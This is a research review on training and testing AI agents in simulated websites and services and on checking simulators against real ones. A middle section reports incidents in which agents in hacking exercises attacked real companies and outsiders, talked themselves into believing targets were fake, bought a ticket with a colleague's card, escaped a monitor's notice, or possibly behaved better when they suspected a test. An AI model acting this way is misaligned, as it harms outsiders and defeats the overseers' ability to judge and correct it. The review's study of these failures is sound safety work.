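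All three benchmarks are simulated. WebArena uses self-hosted sites, WebShop is an artificial shop, and MiniWoB++ is a set of small browser exercises. The results therefore show that skills can carry over from one set of simulated sites to another, but not to live services. Zhang and colleagues point out that the gains were largest on WebShop and MiniWoB++, which are more like the training sites than WebArena is.

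Their most practical finding is which defects to fix first. They put one kind of defect at a time back into the repaired sites and trained the agent again. Common defects in content, such as placeholder text or an implausible price, often did little harm. Rarer defects that made a task impossible, such as a missing submit button, did the most harm. An agent that fails because the button is missing may learn to avoid correct actions.

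The harm a defect does should also depend on the training method. With the group comparison used in *WebHarbor*, an impossible task produces only failures, so the software discards it, which wastes computing time but doesn't mislead the agent. With rejection fine-tuning, an impossible task normally produces no examples to copy, but a check that passes wrong answers adds bad examples. Neither paper tests this directly.

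### Does varying the simulator help?

Even a well-repaired clone has one layout, one set of products and one way of responding. Domain randomization, a method borrowed from robotics, changes these between episodes. In a cloned shop, the search box might move, the filters might be hidden in a menu, an item might sell out, or an order might time out. An agent that has memorised a button's position will then fail, so it has to learn to read the page. Researchers hope the live shop will look to the agent like another variation.

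A direct test would train one agent on a fixed clone and another on a randomized version, with the same tasks and number of episodes, and compare them on the live site. None of the experiments above does this. The closest evidence comes from varying the number of training sites or apps. Chae and colleagues found that their agents generally improved, including on live websites, as they added more training sites. In *GUI-GENESIS*, scores rose steadily as the number of training apps increased from 240 to 480 and then 969, although that test used generated apps. In both cases, adding sites or apps also added tasks, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice rather than variety.

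Awadallah and colleagues say that variety matters more than the amount of data, but they cite other groups' work and don't test the claim themselves. The *LOGIGEN* experiment isolates the effect of variety better. In it, more varied wording from the simulated customer eventually produced the better agent. But language models played the customer in both training and testing, so this is also transfer between simulators.

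Developers already add some of this variety to benchmarks. *WebForge*, for example, includes real product information and images along with its clutter, and argues that this narrows the sim-to-real gap. This is a reasonable way to design a test, but it doesn't show that training on such sites produces a better agent.

Randomization also covers only the differences that developers think of. Moving menus and changing prices wouldn't prepare an agent for the people-search service that ignores a filter with a hyphen in it. Faults also need to occur at a realistic rate. If one in five orders times out in training, an agent may learn to check every order twice, which would waste time on a service that almost never fails.

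### How much real practice is still needed?

The AI researchers Alexander Doria and Herbie Bradley disagree about how much an agent can learn from imperfect simulators. Doria thinks they can teach general skills, which the agent can then complete with a little practice on real software. Bradley worries that people may underestimate how hard the last step is, when an agent has to work on complex public websites.

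The results on unfamiliar websites support the first half of Doria's view, since small models that practised on clones became better at using live sites they had never seen. There is less evidence that a little real practice is then enough to complete the training. The best evidence is Ren and colleagues' retrieval experiment, where training first with the simulated tool and then with the real one worked about as well as using the real tool throughout. This supports starting in simulation, but 70 of the 100 training steps still used the real tool.

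Fara1.5-9B was also trained on both kinds of website, with 60% of its training examples coming from live sites and 12.8% from simulated ones. It scored 89.8% on the four sites in the replica experiment, compared with 83.4% for the model trained mainly on replicas. But it had far more training data, so the difference can't be attributed to the live websites alone.

Bradley's concern is harder to test because the experiments leave out much of what it covers. Tasks in the live benchmarks mostly involve finding public information, and researchers drop tasks on sites that block agents. The tool that Chae and colleagues use to check tasks excludes payments and authentication, so their agents get no checked practice at either. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) warns that an agent may struggle on a live system even when the simulation looks identical, because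 the simulator only approximates hidden processes such as payment. A real bank may decline a card, and an agent that has only seen payments succeed has had no reason to learn how to respond.

Doria and Bradley could both be right, but about different tasks. After training on a clone, an agent seems to need little practice on real software to find a recipe, but it may need a lot to book a flight. Researchers could test this by giving a clone-trained agent increasing amounts of practice on a real booking service, using test accounts, and comparing it with an agent that had practised only on the real service. The result would support Doria if the clone-trained agent reached the same score after a tenth as many real episodes, and would justify Bradley's concern if it needed nearly as many.

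## Do agents behave differently when they think the environment is simulated?

Some agents do, and their behavior can get worse or better. An agent that believes a website is fake may do things there that it would refuse to do on a real one, while an agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

This question is hard to study inside a simulator, because an agent that says the environment is fake is right. The most informative cases are accidents in which agents reached the real internet during a test and continued the exercise. Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents in September 2026.

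### Four tests that reached real systems

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The agents read in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them with access. The agents also ran without the filters that normally block hacking, as is standard in tests of hacking ability.

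| Model | What happened | How the model described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target, then broke into an unrelated company's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
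| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by accident, then entered an outsider's machine | Part of the exercise |

A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. That doesn't show how an agent would usually behave when told to attack something while accidentally connected to the internet, since few of those transcripts can have involved both conditions.

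Only two of the four models said that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.7 called the company's website real but attacked it anyway because it assumed the organisers had included it in the test. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. An agent can therefore excuse harm during a test without believing that the environment is simulated.

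### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). On this account, the agents followed the exercise's instructions but had wrong information about their environment.

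The September assessment withdraws much of this. It attributes the behavior to two faults in the models as well as the configuration mistake. One is biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, or being willing to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said.

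In the July account, Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system by showing each tool output from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding conversation. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real following only about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation following 72% of its actions, and didn't address the question following the rest.

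The comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies answered a direct question, while the original was busy with its task. They also hadn't seen the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. But these factors probably don't explain the whole difference, because the original kept finding evidence against the prompt and interpreting it as support.

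The internal research model did better but still reached the wrong conclusion. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and in that time it read 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for fresh copies.

### Changing the evidence and rerunning

If Mythos 5 attacked because it sincerely believed that the targets were fake, giving it reasons to doubt it should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by editing the record of the incident and letting the model continue from there.

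In one edit, the researchers added signs of a genuine internet connection just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the edit.

When a more explicit edit to the tool output stated that the server was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Its belief that the environment was simulated therefore had some influence on its behavior, and it seems to have continued unless it had proof that the environment was real.

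The timing of reminders also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it.

The other two models responded to different cues:

- **Internal research model.** In July, Anthropic treated this model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. When researchers replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Inserting a statement into its reasoning that the internet was real raised this to 100%, and a statement that it was simulated lowered it to zero. In another test, the researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of losing its target.
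- **Claude Opus 4.7.** Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the model already said so. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% with the extra evidence. A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero.

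These experiments support Anthropic's revised account better than its first one, but each replay started partway through a run, after the model had already chosen its direction, and in longer replays another model wrote the tool outputs. The results are better evidence of what makes an agent stop than of what made it start. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts about the simulation in the models' internal activity, and describes what it found as only weakly suggestive.

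### Agents that say one thing and do another

In a separate incident in July 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents did not get online through a misconfigured connection.

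In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that a model relies on when it continues a long task, adding up to 16 clarifications, such as that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tool outputs, or asked it about the attack.

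After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers then added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise the three replays in which the model ignored the instruction, which is reasonable given the possible harm, but the drop from 25 to 3 is also important. In both investigations, a clear prohibition changed the agent's behaviour far more than evidence from which it could have inferred the same thing.

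Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this mismatch depends on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was fake. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that an AI ran the project, although many human programmers have such files. All the bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the agent continue. Ordinary confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction.

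### What happened in training

Agents trained in simulators full of fake websites may learn that what happens on a website doesn't matter. Anthropic searched its training records for such cases and found that in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the site or application was fake.

These episodes occurred mostly in a subset of tasks that agents do by clicking through screens. Some of the environments were faulty and made the intended solution unavailable, so the model tried other ways to finish, including inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other people's accounts and bypassing warnings. In one episode, it needed to buy a ticket but had no card of its own. It noted that using a colleague's card without permission might be financial misuse, then went ahead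 because it was in a sandbox.

Zhang and colleagues found impossible tasks especially harmful to an agent's skill, and Anthropic's records suggest that these tasks can also lead agents to misbehave. Such tasks aren't unusual. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review in spring 2026 flagged more than 10% of the company's training environments for problems such as exploitable grading, broken tasks and configuration mistakes.

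Anthropic hypothesizes that models trained mostly in simulations may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would explain why Mythos 5 still thought it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. In training, the model was right that the sites were fake, but Anthropic worries about a model going on to decide that harmful acts are acceptable on such sites, since an agent can't always tell a fake site from a real one.

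In the families of screen-based tasks that Anthropic examined, the excuse appeared in 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training and 0.14% late in it. Milder forms of biased reasoning, such as deciding that a rule didn't matter because no test would check it, appeared in roughly 2% to 3% of episodes and didn't become more common. Anthropic concludes that training wasn't consistently rewarding this behaviour, and says it found no single root cause.

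That conclusion seems right for the excuse, but it leaves the hypothesis about simulated training mostly untested. An agent could learn to assume that every website is fake without misbehaving on any of them, and counting bad episodes wouldn't reveal this. How often a model makes the excuse in training also doesn't predict its conduct well. Opus 5 made it in 0.21% of late episodes, slightly more than Mythos 5, yet behaved much better in the tests described below. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one in obvious simulations and the other in environments it couldn't distinguish from live services, then compare how they interpret ambiguous evidence.

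There is better evidence for one remedy, which is training on deliberately impossible tasks that reward the agent only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. It also trained a copy from a midpoint in Mythos 5's training, with more of these and similar tasks. The copy's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

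### Recreating the incidents in simulation

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated versions of them. One was a faulty capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. A language model simulated the surrounding internet and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic measured how often an agent took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system.

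Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. At first sight, the newer models seem much safer but still alarming.

The agents could tell, or at least guess, that the internet was fake. In every run where one of the newer models took a severely harmful action, it had said that at least part of the environment was simulated. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 said the environment was simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but said that the people were bots or actors. No model caused severe harm after stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real.

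If messages from the supposed humans read as if a language model wrote them, an agent can reasonably infer that it is in a simulation. But Mythos 5 also said that the real internet was fake, so its statements in the simulated test may have come from a bias toward calling environments fake. Anthropic didn't repeat its tests for biased reasoning on the simulated runs, so it can't tell whether those statements came from bias or sound reasoning.

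Replaying the real incidents avoids part of this problem because the tool outputs before the replay point came from live systems. In replays starting just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 about 23% of the time. But in replays from a decision point in the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost always proceeded. The newer models look better overall, although each replay covered only one turn and began with another model's choices.

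### Awareness of a simulation and awareness of a test

An agent can recognise that its surroundings are fake without realising that researchers are testing its conduct. These two kinds of awareness seem to have opposite effects. An agent that believes its targets are fake can justify harm more easily, whereas one that suspects a test of its conduct has a reason to behave well.

Järviniemi and colleagues examined both in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each run several times with eight models. They counted how often an agent tried to deliver an attack to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated:

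| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model usually knew that no real attack was taking place. It might be more careful on the live internet. But the attacks broke the rules of its task, whatever it believed about the targets.

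The low rates for Anthropic's newer models could be misleading in the other direction. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. The later models might behave better because of better training, or because they are better at recognising this kind of test. Anthropic favours the training explanation, which the experiment with deliberately impossible tasks supports. But that experiment was also a simulation, so the trained copy might have become better at spotting tests too. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to training.

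A low attack rate can also reflect obstacles in the simulator. The newer Anthropic models' stated reasons for not attacking were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. For Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the stated reasons were mostly practical barriers, such as a CAPTCHA that stopped them from opening an account. GPT-5.5's 0% rate is weak evidence of restraint, because it might have been higher if the simulated sites had left out CAPTCHAs, as many cloned sites do.

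The two groups' results for the same models also differ widely. Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of Anthropic's runs but tried to deliver an attack in only 1% of the institute's. For Mythos 5.1, the figures are 33% and 0.3%. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including faking an identity, which explains part of the gap, and the scenarios and the models that ran them also differed. Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both tests, and that shared result is more reliable than any of the percentages.

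### From a simulated rate to a real one

A simple calculation shows why a rate measured in simulation can be too high or too low. Let s be the share of runs in which an agent treats its surroundings as fake, f its rate of harmful acts in those runs, and r its rate in the others. The overall rate is

R = s × f + (1 − s) × r

Suppose an agent causes harm in 40% of the runs where it thinks the environment is simulated and in 2% of the rest. If it thinks so in 75% of test runs, it causes harm in 30.5% of test runs overall.

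In real use, agents seldom say they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic. If the tested agent made them at that rate and nothing else changed, it would cause harm in about 2.3% of runs, so the test would have overstated the risk thirteenfold.

But the 0.76% is an average over ordinary work, most of which gives an agent no reason to wonder whether its environment is real. When Mythos 5 had a difficult task and no permitted way to finish it, it called its surroundings simulated after 72% of its actions on the real internet. If the belief becomes more common when an agent needs an excuse, the rate in hard, blocked tasks could be close to the test's 30.5%. The 2% could also be wrong, since an agent that took the environment for real might have behaved well because it suspected its conduct was being tested, and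 might cause more harm in ordinary use.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the agent says it is in a simulation. This is sensible because agents have said the same thing before doing real harm. The evidence is strongest when the agent breaks an explicit rule, and weaker when the only objection is that its action would have hurt somebody in a real environment.

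### Designing tests that don't supply the excuse

Some of these problems come from how developers write and run their tests. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the agent finds a working connection, whereas the claim would be false. Testers should also list which systems are in scope and confirm that the task has a solution. Given the research model's behaviour, it may also help to let agents give up without penalty.

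Software that monitors agents can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An agent's reasoning usually helps a monitor, so discarding it isn't a general solution, but a monitor could check the actions both with and without it.

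Most of the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks with wide access to transcripts and staff. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't seem to have published its findings on either set of incidents.

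## How can a simulator be checked against the real service?

The most direct check is to send the same request to the simulator and the live service and compare the replies. Even if these replies match, agents' scores may differ between the two, because agents send requests that weren't compared, and one wrong reply early in an episode can change every later step. To check the scores, a developer also has to run the same agents in both settings.

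### Comparing replies with recorded traffic

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, built mock versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, then checked each one against a real account in four steps:

1. **Capture.** A script sends requests to the real account and saves each request with its reply.
2. **Compare.** Software compares the mock's replies with the saved ones at every level: which fields are present, what type of value each contains, what an empty list looks like, and what a write changes.
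3. **Test.** Automated tests fail if the structure of the mock's replies stops matching.
4. **Track.** A file lists which endpoints have an implementation, a saved reply and a test.

The comparison exposed 11 recurring classes of bug, which the researchers fixed before testing any agents. The last column below gives plausible effects on an agent, which the study didn't measure:

| What the mock did | What the real service does | Possible effect |
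|---|---|---|
| Returned the whole record after a change | Returns a few fields | The agent never learns to read the record back |
| Returned an empty field as "null" | Leaves the field out | A script the agent writes works only on the mock |
| Lacked items that every account has | Always includes them | The agent can't find a default label or calendar |
| Applied the wrong side effects after a write | Follows other rules | Later steps start from the wrong state |
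| Stored a fixed value | Computes the value | A total stays the same after the agent adds an item |

The researchers also logged 65 quirks, meaning behaviours of the real services that surprised them.

In all, they saved 169 pairs of requests and replies and wrote 328 tests, but the coverage is uneven. The Gmail mock has 62 endpoints and only 33 saved pairs, so at least 29 endpoints had no real reply to compare against. The Slack mock implements 45 of the real service's 83 methods. The tests mainly compare structure, so a search that returned the wrong emails in the right format could pass.

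Li and colleagues left two known differences in place. The mock always includes two calendar fields that Google sometimes omits, which doesn't affect any grader. The Docs mock also handles comments and permissions itself, whereas Google handles them through Drive. This makes tasks simpler for the agent, but an agent trained on the mock would learn to send those requests to the wrong address.

Where no recording exists, a language model might help spot suspicious replies. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) gives a model the results of a coding agent's tool calls, about half real and half written by another model, and asks it to score how likely each is to be real. This could catch a reply with an odd format, but not a wrong account balance that looks believable.

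### Replaying calls from the same starting state

A fair comparison has to start the simulator and the real service from the same data, because a service's reply depends on its stored data as well as its code. Suppose a recorded call to the real calendar returned Ana's three meetings on Friday. A simulator that has no record of Ana will return "not found" even if its code is perfect. The two can also agree by accident, for instance if both return an error, one because Ana is missing and the other because it can't read the date.

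Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, did this for Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars. They had built their simulator by sending valid and deliberately invalid calls to real servers through test accounts. A language model then studied the replies and wrote code to reproduce them. To check the result, the researchers took 50 recorded interactions with 14 Lark tools, of which half had succeeded and half had failed. For each one, they worked out what data the real account must have held, loaded it into the simulator and repeated the call. They did the same with a simulator written from documentation alone:

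| Measure | Documentation only | Recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in both | 12 | 23 |
| Failed in both | 17 | 24 |
| Succeeded only in the simulator | 8 | 1 |
| Succeeded only on the real service | 13 | 2 |
| **Agreement on success or failure** | **58.0%** | **94.0%** |
| Simulated successes that were real (precision) | 60.0% | 95.8% |
| Real successes that the simulator reproduced (recall) | 48.0% | 92.0% |
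| F1, which combines precision and recall | 53.3% | 93.8% |
| Text similarity to the real reply: TF-IDF | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| ROUGE | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| BLEU | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| METEOR | 0.32 | 0.87 |

Agreement of 58% is a poor result, since a coin toss would agree with the real service about 50% of the time. The simulator written from documentation rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, which would make agents look worse than they are. It also accepted 8 of the 25 invalid calls, which would make them look better. This result is the best direct evidence that documentation isn't enough to build a faithful mock.

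The 94% agreement is impressive, but it comes from only 50 calls, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%. Even if the simulator did agree with Lark on 94% of calls, about 46% of ten-call episodes would contain at least one disagreement, assuming errors were independent. If any of the 50 calls were also used to write the simulator, the figure would be too high for new requests. It also covers only Lark, one of the 12 personal services in the benchmark.

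Rebuilding a simulator's starting data from a recording of the real service can hide some faults. Suppose a search of the real calendar for one date returned three meetings. The recording doesn't include the meetings that the search left out, so a simulator loaded with only those three would return the right answer even if it ignored the date. Saving the account's full contents before each call would avoid this, and is feasible with a test account.

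Replay also works only for recorded requests. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) distinguishes two ways to replay traffic when testing an agent. The simpler one returns the recorded replies in their original order, so it breaks if the agent makes its calls in a different order. The other looks up a reply that matches the agent's inputs and the current state of the session. Neither has a valid reply when the agent does something new, which a better agent is likely to do.

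### Listing what the simulator leaves out

Checking every feature of a large service is impractical, but developers can at least publish what they left out. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, simulate 35 services with 809 tools, and their paper lists the omissions and changes for each one. A few of them would matter to many users:

- Google Sheets stores formulas but doesn't calculate them, and supports 4 of the 69 types of batch update.
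- Stripe refunds succeed immediately.
- Gmail skips unknown recipients when it delivers a message.
- Merging a change on GitHub keeps the files from the new branch instead of combining the work in both branches.
- Slack has no rate limits.

From this list, a company can tell that a good *MultiVerse* score is weak evidence that an agent can maintain spreadsheets, and that the benchmark never tests whether an agent waits for confirmation before issuing a refund.

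The *MultiVerse* code passes 33,000 tests, but Yang and colleagues state that these measure whether it matches the documentation, not whether it matches the live services. They checked only Google Calendar against live accounts, at four levels of permission. This limitation is important because the Lark simulator did so badly when it relied on documentation, although *MultiVerse* had far more human review. The list of differences also can't include any that the developers never noticed.

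In *CUA-Gym*, Wang and colleagues also disclose that their cloned applications run stubs that always behave the same way where the real product would process a payment or share a file with another account. Without this disclosure, a user might assume from the familiar screen that the clone checks the payment.

A long list of omissions may sound worse than it is, since nobody may use the missing features. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *PhoneWorld*, address this by weighting an app's pages by how often they appear in recordings of the real app. The weight of page p is

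f(p) = visits to p / visits to all pages

A clone's coverage can be weighted by each page's share of visits. If 40% of visits are to the search page, a clone without search loses 40 points, while one without a rarely opened settings page loses almost nothing. In an audit of four apps, the clones displayed pages that account for 97.7% of visits, but coverage fell to 92.4% for navigation and 73.0% for working functions. Checking screenshots alone would have missed most of that problem. The weights come from exploratory recordings, so they may not match how customers use the apps. A rarely visited page, such as the one for cancelling an order, may also be essential.

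### Does a reliable grader make mocks an adequate proxy?

*ClawEnvKit* supports its argument about shared interfaces by examining runs in which an agent made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4 out of 1, because some of these might be correct solutions that the grader didn't recognise. In 43 of the 52 such runs, the agent used a wrong parameter name and the mock rejected the call. In 5, the agent didn't retry after an injected error, and the remaining 4 had other execution errors. None was a correct solution, so the paper concludes that grading errors don't distort the scores and that mocks are a sufficient proxy.

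The first conclusion is reasonable for the inspected runs. The second doesn't follow, because the inspection tested the grader, not the mock. The 43 rejected calls count as the agent's mistakes only because the mock rejected them. A live service might also reject them, or it might ignore the unknown parameter and return a plausible result, as happened with a badly formatted filter in the differential probe. The agent might then have succeeded, or it might have failed without noticing. Sending those 43 requests to the live services would show whether they are rejected there too.

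The inspection also covers only low scores. A mock that is too lenient produces false passes, which are among the high scores.

Another argument in the paper is that each agent's scores on the full benchmark of 1,040 tasks and a short version of 104 are within 2% of each other. Both versions use the same mocks, so even identical scores couldn't rule out a fault in the mocks. The paper's results also include a wider gap, with MiniMax M2.5 scoring 43.6 on the full version and 51.4 on the short one.

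The same objection applies to comparing one simulator with another, since two simulators may agree because both make the same wrong guess about the real software. In *OccuBench* (2026), language models simulate workplace tools, and 24 of 28 pairs of agents ranked in the same order under two of these models. Such comparisons can still expose a bad simulator. When GPT-5.2 simulated the tools, it invented rooms and left out information the agents needed, so agents with the right plan failed.

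*ClawEnvKit* also acknowledges that an agent may learn to exploit predictable mock replies and then fail on real services. It suggests running a subset of tasks against live sandboxed services, which addresses this problem better than the inspection does.

### Scoring the same agents in both settings

A developer can measure the sim-to-real gap directly by giving several agents the same tasks in the simulator and on the live service, using test accounts for tasks that change something. The grader, the time limit and each agent's software should be the same in both, and the two sets of runs should be close together in time.

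Suppose that five agents each attempt 100 tasks in both settings:

| Agent | Simulation | Live | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 48 | 22 |
| B | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| C | 55 | 41 | 14 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| E | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| **Mean** | **55.4** | **40.0** | **15.4** |

Every agent scores higher in the simulator than on the real service, by 15.4 points on average. Roboticists call this average gap the mean bias error, and *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses it to check a simulator of surgical robots.

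A simulator with a large gap can still be useful for choosing an agent if it ranks them correctly. The Spearman rank correlation measures this. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents, then without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here A and B swap places, and so do D and E. Each of these four agents has a rank difference of 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Even a random ordering of five agents would reach 0.8 or more about one time in 15. Also, A ranks first in the simulator but second in the live test.

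It is unclear whether that is a mistake. The standard error of a score near 50% on 100 tasks is about 5 points, so live scores of 48 and 50 can't be told apart. If the results were independent, a 2-point difference would exceed the usual 95% margin of error only with about 4,800 live tasks per agent. Using the same tasks for both agents reduces that number, but probably not enough to make the test worthwhile. The sensible conclusion is that A and B are both better than D and E, and that a buyer should choose between A and B on cost or speed.

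### How roboticists measure agreement

Robotics researchers have more experience with paired tests and commonly report three measures of agreement. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses all three. Two of them are Spearman's and Pearson's correlations. Pearson's measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, and is 0.88 for the five agents above. Neither correlation reflects a constant gap between simulated and live scores, since subtracting 20 points from every live score would leave both unchanged.

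The third is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced because some ranking mistakes cost more than others. For each agent, it finds every other agent that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference between their real scores. It then averages these differences:

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs in the wrong order

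where Rᵢ is agent i's real score on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the largest violation is 0.02 for A and B, 0.01 for D and E, and zero for C. The average is 0.06/5 = 0.012, which correctly shows that the simulator's ranking mistakes are small.

MMRV also limits how far the simulator's first choice can fall below the best agent in live score. If the gap is L, each of those two agents adds at least L to the sum that MMRV averages, so for n agents L can't exceed n × MMRV / 2. Here the limit is 3 points and the actual gap is 2. The limit applies to the measured live scores, which are still uncertain.

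A high Pearson correlation gives much weaker protection against choosing the wrong agent when few agents are compared. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) calculates the worst loss consistent with published correlations. For one robot task with four control programs, the reported correlation was 0.958, yet the program ranked first in simulation could still succeed 35 percentage points less often than the best one. For example, suppose the four programs really succeed 100%, 65%, 0% and 0% of the time, and the simulator scores the first two at about 82%, with the second slightly ahead. The correlation is about 0.958 because the simulator separates the good programs from the useless ones, but it ranks the wrong good program first. The simulator in the actual study made no ranking mistakes, but the correlation alone couldn't have shown that.

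In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google's video-based simulator ranked eight robot control programs correctly but gave them lower success rates than they achieved on real robots. It would be useful for choosing a program but misleading for predicting how often that program will work.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports a real case similar to the five-agent example. The RoboTwin simulator ranked the model HyVLA first of five, but HyVLA came fourth on the real robot, and Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was only 0.40. After the researchers repaired the simulator's physics, the correlation rose to 0.97. But each model had only 30 real trials, and four of the five succeeded in 24, 23, 21 and 20 of them, so a few lucky trials could have changed their order. The repair may well have helped, but the jump from 0.40 to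 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks.

A similar problem affects *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), which tested whether choosing test conditions more carefully would improve a simulator's ranking of five models. MMRV improved slightly, from 0.064 to 0.056, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to +0.10. The results of the real robot trials were too uncertain to show which set of conditions was better, and more simulated runs wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

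### Paired tests of software agents

Paired tests are rarer for software agents. *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same correlations to online shopping. Its system explores a live shop, writes an anonymous description of the shop's structure and features, and builds a synthetic twin from that description. This costs about $60 per shop. Agents' success rates on matching tasks in the live shops and their twins had a Pearson correlation of 0.954 and a Spearman correlation of 0.964.

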